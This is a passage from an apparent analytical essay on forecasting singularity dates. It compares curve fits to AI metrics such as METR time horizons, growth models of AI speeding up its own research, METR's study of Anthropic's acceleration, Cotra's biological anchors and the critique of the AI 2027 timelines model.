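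The rule can be used, with care, to put a probability on a crossing date. At a doubling time of 131 days, the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours in autumn 2028, about 2.4 years after Alexander's post. The chance that the trend lasts until then is about 74% if it began in 2019 and about 49% if it began in early 2024. These are reasonable starting points for a forecaster who knows nothing about AI. Alexander thinks that anyone who claims to know more should produce an explicit model, with projections of data-centre construction and algorithmic progress. Ge and colleagues offered a mechanism, but they inferred the date of the slowdown from the horizons, not from separate evidence about how far reasoning can be improved.

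### Counting systems and papers

A plateau can also come from the choice of metric. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, define the singularity as the point at which superintelligent AI sets off an intelligence explosion, and conclude that it won't come in the foreseeable future. Their metric is the cumulative number of notable AI systems since 1950, to which they fitted a sum of three logistic curves:

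a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

Each curve represents one wave of AI research and has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ. The midpoints fall in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. Jin and colleagues project that the third wave, deep learning, will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation appears.

The end date depends partly on the convention that a wave ends two standard deviations after its midpoint. For the third wave, that is 15.7 years after the midpoint, or 2040, when the curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. A cumulative count can't fall, so the end of a wave means a decline in the number of new systems per year. But the data end in 2023, before the fitted midpoint, so the ceiling of 1,665 systems is an extrapolation subject to the warning in the first table. The first two waves had ceilings of 15 and 63, so a forecaster who knew only those would have expected fewer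 than 80 notable systems in total.

Jin and colleagues' model, which uses three logistic curves, fits much better than an exponential, and they argue that their results strongly refute exponential growth. But in the same comparison, a log-periodic power law, the wavy hyperbola that Johansen and Sornette used, fits almost as well, and it becomes infinite at a finite date. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, the power law scores 168.9 and the three logistics score 168.6 (lower is better). The data therefore don't distinguish between a wave that fades by 2040 and a curve with a singularity.

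As a check, they fitted a logistic to the cumulative number of AI papers and got a midpoint in late 2024 and an end in 2036. The results for separate fields are less reassuring. For papers on language, the midpoint is early 2022, so the rate of new papers should already have been falling when ChatGPT came out later that year.

Neither the number of notable systems nor the number of papers measures capability. GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra each count as one system. If developers released 100 notable systems every year, each twice as capable as those of the year before, capability would grow exponentially while the cumulative count rose in a straight line. A field in which a few companies train ever larger models might produce fewer notable systems as it advances. The number of papers measures research effort and attention, which may drive later progress but can also grow without it. These projections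 forecast activity in the field and give no reason to expect a ceiling on what AI can do.

### A date from one curve in five

Pedersen ran into a related problem from the other side in a half-joking blog post of February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He wanted a curve that becomes infinite, so he fitted a hyperbola,

x(t) = k/(T − t) + c,

to five series. They were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge), the number of tokens a dollar buys, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot, and the yearly number of AI papers about "emergence", meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in larger models.

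When he looked for the T that best fitted all five series together, the result was always the latest date he allowed, so the "singularity date" was just the limit he had set on the search. This happened because a straight line described most of the series best, and a hyperbola whose T is far away is almost straight over a few years. He then fitted each series separately, and only the count of papers on emergence had a best fit at a finite date, in 2034. Without that series, the best date was again the latest one allowed. Correcting three errors that a reader found in the MMLU scores did not change the date at all.

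Anyone who fits a hyperbola should check whether the fit keeps improving as T moves further away. If it does, the data don't determine a date. Pedersen found only one date, and he says it concerns excitement among researchers. The Copilot series had only two points, and a hyperbola of this kind can fit any two points exactly.

His other conclusion, that machines are improving at a constant rate, depends on the scale he used. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of tokens per dollar, because the values covered five orders of magnitude, and a straight line on that scale means that tokens per dollar grew exponentially.

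Walsh (2016) turns this into a general objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He defines the singularity as the point where a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He notes that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale, since exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. Current AI measurements differ in this way, since METR's horizon has been doubling while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year. Under Walsh's definition, someone could therefore say that machine capability is or isn't growing exponentially, depending on which chart they choose.

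The objection is a serious problem for definitions based on the shape of growth, but not for a date based on a threshold. If a horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 hours after ten years. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, it rises by one unit a year and reaches 10, the logarithm of 1,024, at the same time. The scale affects the date only by influencing which curve a forecaster chooses, because it changes which curve looks simple and how much each error counts.

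### Checks before choosing a curve

For a metric that has grown by several orders of magnitude, the forecaster should fit the curve to logarithms, unless the measurement errors are about the same absolute size at every level. The errors in METR's time-horizon measurements are closer to a constant factor, so logarithms suit them. Plotting the fitted curve on a logarithmic chart also reveals poor fits, such as a sigmoid that puts GPT-2's time horizon at a tenth of a millisecond.

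A forecaster can test a curve by hiding the most recent year of data and trying to predict it. Leaving out scattered points is a weaker test, because the curve can be fitted to the points on both sides of each gap. On METR's current tasks, GPT-4 scored four minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored one hour in February 2025. An exponential through those two points doubles every six months and predicts 3.7 hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours. A logistic through the same two points would have predicted less than the exponential and missed by more. This test therefore favours a curve that grows faster than an exponential, though a single later model is weak evidence.

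Several forms will usually remain plausible, and the forecaster should project them all. In the forum reanalysis of METR's data, the three curves that keep rising give dates that span ten months for a one-month horizon and 31 months for a 125-year horizon. The forecaster can report that spread. The saturating curve gives no date, so the forecaster has to assign it a probability instead, based on a reason to expect a ceiling.

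A good reason to expect a trend to slow identifies the limit and lets the forecaster estimate it without using the trend itself. An epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect, and the size of the population is known in advance. For AI, *METR Time Horizons* comes close to this standard. It attributes the recent growth in horizons, about tenfold a year, to reinforcement learning, and expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The arithmetic is sound, because going from 1% of the budget to 50% multiplies the computing power for reinforcement learning by 50, on top of any growth in the budget, but after that its share can at most double. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that The Information reported in November 2026, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

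Kwa and colleagues list mechanisms that could bend the curve either way. Limits on computation would slow growth, and training models to carry out long sequences of actions may give only a one-time boost. But an AI that could do everything human experts can, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon by definition. If developers ever build one, the horizon will have grown faster than exponentially to reach that point, though the machine's speed and intelligence would still be finite.

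## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own development

Projecting a past doubling time forward assumes that whatever produces the growth will keep working at the same pace. That was roughly true of AI while people did all the research, but it stops being true once developers use each system to build the next, because each improvement then brings the following one sooner.

Even weak feedback matters a great deal when the threshold is far away. Let D be the length of the next doubling, and suppose each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. The wait for n doublings is then

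t = D × (1 − q^n)/(1 − q).

If every doubling takes two years, 5 doublings take 10 years and 30 take 60. If the first takes two years and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before (q = 0.9), 5 doublings take 8.2 years and 30 take 19.2. Feedback of this strength barely changes the date for a threshold 5 doublings away, but it brings a billionfold threshold like Kurzweil's, which is about 30 doublings away, forward by about 40 years.

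### Exponents below, at and above one

The rule dX/dt = gX^φ, which Hakenes and Irmen applied to knowledge, covers growth with and without this kind of acceleration, because φ sets how strongly the level X feeds back into growth. To solve the equation, divide both sides by X^φ and integrate from a starting value of 1. For any φ other than 1, the result is

X^(1 − φ) = 1 + (1 − φ)gt.

If φ is below 1, the right-hand side rises in a straight line and X grows as a power of time. It never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate, gX^(φ − 1), falls as X rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ equals 1, the percentage rate is always g and X = e^(gt), an ordinary exponential. If φ is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks and reaches zero at

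t = 1/((φ − 1)g),

when X becomes infinite. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before, so the 10% shortening in the example corresponds to a φ of about 1.15.

In the table, g is 0.1, so every curve starts out growing at 10% a year.

| φ | Years to grow 100-fold | Years to grow 10,000-fold | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 1,980 | Never |
| 0.9 | 58 | 151 | Never |
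| 1 | 46 | 92 | Never |
| 1.1 | 37 | 60 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 19.8 | 20 |

X eventually becomes infinite if the exponent φ is 1.1, but never if it is 0.9. Hundredfold growth takes 37 years in the first case and 58 in the second. Raising φ from 1.1 to 1.5 halves the 37-year wait. The time to reach a finite threshold therefore depends more on the size of φ than on whether φ is above or below 1.

### Why old data give little warning

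Moravec explored a model, described by Sandberg, in which people and computers share the research. People add one unit of knowledge X per unit of time, and computers add an amount equal to their speed, e^X:

dX/dt = 1 + e^X.

While computers are slow, knowledge grows steadily and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If V is the computers' contribution to research divided by people's, the time left until the model reaches infinity is log₂(1 + 1/V) times the original doubling time. If that doubling time was two years, the time left is 13 years when computers add 1% to the pace of research, seven years when they add 10%, and two years when they double it.

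For most of that time, a chart of computer speed would look like a plain exponential. Moravec thought the assumed link between knowledge and speed was probably far too optimistic. But feedback of any strength can start as a small addition to human work, so a steady trend in past data doesn't rule out such feedback.

In Kurzweil's more moderate model, growth becomes enormously fast but stays finite at every date. Knowledge and technology drive each other, which produces exponential growth, and steadily growing computing resources raise the growth rate. Sandberg asks why those resources should grow at a fixed rate when better technology would presumably increase them. If they responded to knowledge at all, he says, this model would essentially also reach infinity at a finite date.

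### Solomonoff's model

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled what would happen once machines could do research almost as well as people. Let C be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The number of people is constant, and spending at a rate R adds machines:

dC/dt = R × x.

The growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the size of the community:

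dx/dt = A × C × x.

If A is ln 2/4, or 0.173, the original community doubles computing per dollar every four years, and a community twice as large does it every two. Multiplying the equation for C by A × C gives A × C × dC/dt = R × dx/dt. Integrating both sides shows that R × x equals R + A(C² − 1)/2, so

dC/dt = R + A(C² − 1)/2.

For large C, growth has an exponent of 2, so the community becomes infinite at a finite date. The third column of the table gives that date, found by integrating the equation. Sandberg's printed values are slightly later, at 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years.

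| Spending R | Machines added in a year at starting prices | Years to infinity | Years with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As many as the whole community | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | A tenth of the community | 11.0 | 17.9 |
| 0.01 | A hundredth of the community | 21.4 | 29.4 |

Cutting spending a hundredfold delays infinity by 17 years. Without feedback, computing would take 27 years to become a hundred times cheaper and offset the cut, so the growing community shortens the delay by about ten years. In the last column, the only change is that a community four times as large improves computers only twice as fast. This delays infinity by five to eight years but does not prevent it.

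The model's timeline begins when machines reach near-human ability in research, so it can't predict when that will happen. It also ignores practical delays, such as the time it takes to build chip factories.

### How much research has to pay off

Solomonoff's community never runs out of easy improvements. Economic models can drop that assumption. In one version from Sandberg's survey, with a constant number of people, technology S grows as

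dS/dt = B × K^β × S^θ,

where K is capital, B is a constant, and β and θ measure how much capital and existing technology help research. Investment makes capital grow roughly in step with technology, so S grows approximately as S^(β + θ). It can become infinite if β + θ is greater than 1, even when neither is above 1 alone. Growing population supplied the feedback in Kremer's model. Here capital supplies it, and computers that do research are capital.

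For software research, we can express the same condition with one number, r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that effort depends on the amount of hardware and how efficiently the software uses it. Doubling the hardware doubles the effort, which produces r doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort, so these r doublings lead to r² more, then r³, and so on.

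If r is 0.5, these gains add up to one doubling, compared with half a doubling without feedback. Software then improves twice as fast, but the acceleration stops there. If r is above 1, each round of gains is larger than the last, and progress accelerates even without added hardware. A doubled pace of research is therefore not enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

A rough estimate of r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times research effort doubles. Effort is hard to measure, but if it has grown as fast as the computation used for notable models, 4.1× a year, then r is 0.33 when efficiency grows 1.6× a year, 0.78 at 3× and 1.27 at 6×. All three efficiency growth rates come from published studies, so the evidence doesn't settle whether r is above 1. If effort has grown more slowly than computation, all three values of r are too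 low.

Sandberg also cites Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the money invested. If investment grows exponentially, findings come at a constant rate. For findings to come faster, AI would have to raise the percentage growth rate of research effort, not just increase the effort once.

AI could also accelerate the economy without changing the returns to research. Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which machines replace human workers. Factories can produce these machines on demand, whereas people take years to grow up, so output in the model doubles in months instead of years, even though faster economic growth doesn't speed up technical progress.

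### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the feedback is today comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

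According to extracts on the blog thezvi, the data METR received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

In return, METR let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, which is why most of the key evidence is missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". His reasons are plausible,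 but outsiders can't check the central judgement because of the redactions.

METR's main metric was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that the models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

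Doubling the slope of the ECI would take more than doubling the pace of software research. ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which depends on both training compute and the quality of methods and data. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so better methods and data must account for the whole acceleration.

Anthropic's growth rates are secret, but we can illustrate the size of the change with the earlier example rates. Physical computation grew 2.7-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, for a combined 0.91 orders of magnitude a year. Multiplying that by 1.9 gives 1.73. Physical computation still contributes 0.43, which leaves 1.30 for efficiency, or a 20-fold gain each year. Software progress would then be 2.7 times as fast as before on the logarithmic scale.

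METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would be 1.18. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast with AI's help as without it. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

### Which metric and which models

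Two outside analyses show how much the estimated acceleration depends on the way the trend line is drawn. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates for different turning points, using models up to Claude Mythos Preview. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with different samples and trend lines. The table lists these results with METR's estimates and two productivity figures.

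| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9× |
| AECI without the newest unreleased models | 1.7× |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |
| AECI up to Mythos Preview, trend changes at Opus 4.5 | 1.86× |
| AECI up to Mythos Preview, trend changes at Opus 4.6 | 4.28× |
| AECI with a single jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63× |
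| Code merged per engineer | 8× |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12× |

The 4.28 comes from a gain of about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A forecaster who projected that slope would have treated one unusually good model as a trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested at the time that the jump might be due to chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large one-time increase in training computation. The later models make chance less likely, and METR's data on computation count against a one-time increase.

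According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Forecasters who rely on released models may therefore notice a change in pace months late.

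The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls of staff who used Anthropic's best internal model. A few months earlier, they had reported half that for Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company as much. In a May note on surveys, METR (2026) also cited a study in which people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

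If the same error applied here, staff who thought their work took a twelfth (8%) of the usual time would actually have needed 48% of it, a speed-up of about twofold. The correction is crude because it comes from other people using other tools, but it shows how staff could report a 12-fold speed-up when their pace had only doubled.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) argued from this figure that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed, and the assumption about quality is doubtful when AI writes most of the code. An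 outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at only 1.4-fold at the start of 2026 and about 1.6-fold by spring.

Small differences around a factor of two matter to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research instead of from computation or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has crossed it. She works at METR, but she did not take part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence.

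Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher one plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator, but the benchmark data have an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

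### A late start or feedback?

Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the period used for comparison. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to a normal pace could look like acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a specific version of this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the public ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled. Anthropic may simply have benefited later from the same large-scale reinforcement learning.

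Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This counts against a one-time gain, but not against nostalgebraist's explanation of a late start, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. METR's 80% estimate is evidence against a late start, though most of the reasoning behind the estimate is redacted. On the public data, a late start explains the timing about as well as feedback does. The new slope should stay constant if the cause was a late start, and get steeper if feedback continues.

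Naam found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks has lagged behind METR's trend, which is a reason to doubt strong feedback. He and METR looked at different companies, and both could be right if AI mostly helps people with short pieces of work. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and seldom by working alone.

If AI did 40% of the work instantly and none of the rest, research would go 1.67 times as fast, and could go no faster until AI took over more of the work. That speedup is close to the 1.6-fold effect implied by METR's estimate. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data for the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

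### From a faster pace to a date

A forecaster can include these possibilities by measuring the distance to the threshold in years of progress at the old rate, which was about 15 AECI points a year. Suppose the threshold was five such years away in October 2026, when Anthropic's pace was about twice the old rate.

| Pace after October 2026 | AECI gain by October 2027 | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|
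| Falls back to the old rate | 15 points | October 2031 |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 30 points | Spring 2029 |
| Doubles every year | 43 points | Spring 2028 |
| Doubles with every two old years of progress | 51 points | End of 2027 |

In the last row, the rate of progress rises with the progress already made, so the curve becomes infinite in spring 2028. Cotra's naive extrapolation is even faster, implying superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both projections assume, from about one year of data, that the feedback stays equally strong at levels of ability nobody has observed.

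The second row fits a late start or a fixed amount of help from AI, and it is the safer central case on present evidence. The last row should still get a substantial probability, because METR's team found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. The gains predicted in the two rows differ by 21 points by October 2027, but testing them will also require published scores for unreleased models.

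## Measuring how far the date moves when the metric changes

Two forecasters who agree about every trend can still give dates decades apart if they project different metrics. The table compares the main metrics, each with a low and a high threshold. Every row except the last two assumes that the current doubling time continues. The revenue row starts from the estimate in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the leading AI companies' revenue is about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually.

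| Metric | Present value | Doubling time | Low threshold | High threshold | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s for $1,000 | 8.75 × 10^13 (end of 2025) | 1.7 years | 10^13: passed | 10^17: 2043 | Cheap chips match an estimate of the brain's speed |
| Largest disk | 30 terabytes (2025) | 5 years | 125 megabytes: passed | 1 petabyte: 2050 | One disk matches an estimate of a person's memory |
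| Effective compute of the largest training run, with flat spending | 10^25 FLOP (2024) | 6 months | 10^24: passed | 10^41: 2050 | Training matches the computation of a human lifetime, or of evolution |
| 50% time horizon on METR's tasks | 12 hours (February 2026) | 131 days | 167 hours: mid-2027 | 2,000 hours: autumn 2028 | AI completes half of all month-long, or year-long, tasks |
| 50% time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | 2.2 hours (October 2026) | 5 months | 167 hours: spring 2029 | 2,000 hours: end of 2030 | The same, on a company's own work |
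| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $20 billion a year (end of 2025) | 6 months | $10 trillion: 2030 | $100 trillion: end of 2031 | AI brings in a large part of the world's income |
| World output on a hyperbola | Growing 3% a year | 23 years, then ever shorter | Large multiples: shortly before 2047 | Infinity: 2047 | Economic growth explodes |
| 50% time horizon on a saturating curve | Data up to GPT-5.2 | Ever longer | 167 hours: almost never | 2,000 hours: almost never | Progress levels off first |

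Storage, processing speed and training computation have passed their low thresholds without a singularity. METR's time horizon reaches both of its thresholds by late 2028, while OpenAI's research tasks and AI revenue reach theirs between 2029 and 2031. World output gives a mid-century date, as do the high thresholds for hardware and training, but the saturating curve gives no date.

The singularity date for world output depends more on fitting a hyperbola than on choosing output as the metric. If output keeps growing by 3% a year, it will be only ten times its present size around 2104.

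Dates forecast from time horizons also depend on which tasks the forecaster measures. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on easily checked programming tasks at around 20 times METR's figure, and the horizon on tasks picked at random inside AI companies at a half to a third of it. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, starting from the easily checked tasks makes the forecast date 19 months earlier, and starting from the company tasks makes it four to seven months later. The much larger gap that Naam found at 80% success implies a delay of nearly two years.

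### Why the dates can't be averaged

The seven dates in the high-threshold column average about 2040, but none of the seven events is due that year. Adding a row for Kurzweil's threshold of all human brains, which the price trend reaches in 2094, would move the average to 2047. The average depends on which rows are in the table, and it isn't a forecast of any event.

Each row dates a different event, and the choice of event can affect the date as much as the choice of trend. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

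A forecaster can still combine the rows logically. If the singularity requires several conditions, it can't come before the last one is met, but if any one of them is enough, it comes when the first is met. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI must be able to complete year-long tasks and run at 10^15 FLOP/s on $1,000 of hardware. METR's trend meets the first condition in autumn 2028 and the price trend meets the second in 2031, so the forecast is 2031. Averaging the two dates would give early 2030, before the price condition is met.

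### Changing one input at a time

One-at-a-time sensitivity testing shows which input matters most within a single forecast. The forecaster changes one input, keeps the others fixed and notes how far the date moves, then restores that input before changing the next. The table shows the results for METR's time horizon. The baseline forecast uses a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling time of 131 days and a threshold of 2,000 hours.

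| Change | Crossing date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Autumn 2028 | |
| Present horizon of 6 hours | Early 2029 | 4 months |
| Threshold of 20,000 hours | End of 2029 | 14 months |
| Doubling time of 196 days | Early 2030 | 16 months |
| Higher threshold and slower doubling together | Late 2031 | 37 months |

The two largest single delays add up to 30 months, but making both changes together delays the crossing by 37 months. The extra seven months come from the higher threshold adding 3.3 doublings, each of which takes 65 days longer because of the other change. Testing one change at a time misses such interactions, so a forecaster should also test combinations that seem likely to occur together.

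The size of each change also matters, because a forecaster could make any input look important by varying it enough. Halving the present value, for example, is a smaller change than multiplying the threshold by ten. It is best to vary each input over the range that informed people defend.

### Cotra's model with other people's inputs

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supplied such a range for Cotra's biological-anchors model, which estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. The organisers recruited 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and 89 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left the rest of it unchanged.

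The last column below gives estimates of how far each answer alone would move the date. They come from a simplified model in which growth rates stay constant and Cotra's inputs reach the threshold in 2050. For algorithmic efficiency, the model uses 2.5 years, a value within her range.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Effect on a 2050 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 | 2 years later |
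| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 4 years later |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | 4 years later |
| Time for spending on that run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 8 years later |
| Time for better methods to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 4 years earlier |

The ranking agrees with Hadshar, who names the doubling time of spending as the largest single source of the difference. In the simplified model, all five changes together delay the date by 13 years. In the full model, they move the median from 2050 to about 2090, which is about 50 years later than the 2040 median in Cotra's 2022 update.

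The full model gives a longer delay because it spreads its probability over a very wide range of thresholds and assumes that growth can slow. With Cotra's inputs, the probability that a developer could afford the training run by 2050 was 46%. With the superforecasters' inputs, it was 20%. That probability then rises by less than one percentage point a year, to 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and takes 40 years to reach 50%. When a probability curve is this flat, a shift in the median exaggerates the disagreement behind it. Also reporting the probability by a fixed year avoids this problem.

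Some of the disagreement came from what the questions measured. Tournament forecasters predicted the retail price of a chip, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a third to a half of that price. The question about methods concerned image classification, where she expected faster progress than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need.

The superforecasters' forecast of spending, the input with the largest effect on the date, looks the weakest and seems to have been badly wrong. It implies that the largest AI experiment would cost only about $300 million in 2050. By 2023, the most expensive training run had already passed their median for 2024, though it was still far below Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. The hardware cost of the leading clusters then doubled about every 13 months up to 2025.

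The rerun did not change Cotra's thresholds, although they span 17 orders of magnitude. In the simplified model, each order of magnitude delays the date by almost three years, so the highest anchor gives a date 47 years later than the lowest. If the true threshold is near the bottom of her range, even the slow growth predicted by the superforecasters is compatible with a very early date.

The superforecasters probably didn't accept the model either. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, against the model's 35%. But the survey defined transformative AI by its effect, as AI that causes world output to rise more than 15% above its previous peak in a year, whereas the model estimates only when the training run becomes affordable. The same group gave a probability of 13% for AI that could cheaply replace human labour.

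### titotal's critique of AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying timelines model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, considered 2027 the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028.

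In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and objected most strongly to a "superexponential" curve that had about 40% of the weight (titotal, 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*). The curve started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value.

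Sensitivity testing shows that the forecast date depends on the time horizon an AI must reach to count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the required horizon was ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought it was only a month and a half. The table shows when this curve and an exponential with the same initial doubling time cross each threshold, before allowing for AI speeding up research.

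| Starting horizon and threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, 1.5 months | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes, 10 years | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds, 1.5 months | 45 months | 206 months |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the superexponential crossing by only 15 months. A Reddit user made the same cut in the full simulation, which also included slower curves. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The crossing date and the most likely date hardly respond to the data, so they depend mostly on the choice of curve. The forecasters had given the 10% figure no margin of error.

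titotal then drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data, without endorsing any of them.

| Curve | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| A milder superexponential | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
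| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The mid-2026 dates have passed without a superhuman coder. Three of the four remaining curves still give dates from 2027 to 2035. On the slower curves, the choice of threshold matters again and moves the date by two to four years.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It acknowledged several errors and paid titotal $500. Fixing one bug in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research moved the median nine months later. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

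The project kept the superexponential curve and said that it should have had more weight. Besides pointing to the infinite horizon of an AI that can do tasks of any length, the project argued in its reply that very long tasks all rely on the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they don't establish how much, and the 10% figure was a guess.

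The two sides also disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal advised against basing life decisions on it and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The project replied that decisions such as whether to start law school depend on a view about timing, even if nobody writes it down, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right as long as the model's users know which inputs drive the date, which was hard to see in the published version.

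### Four revisions in a year

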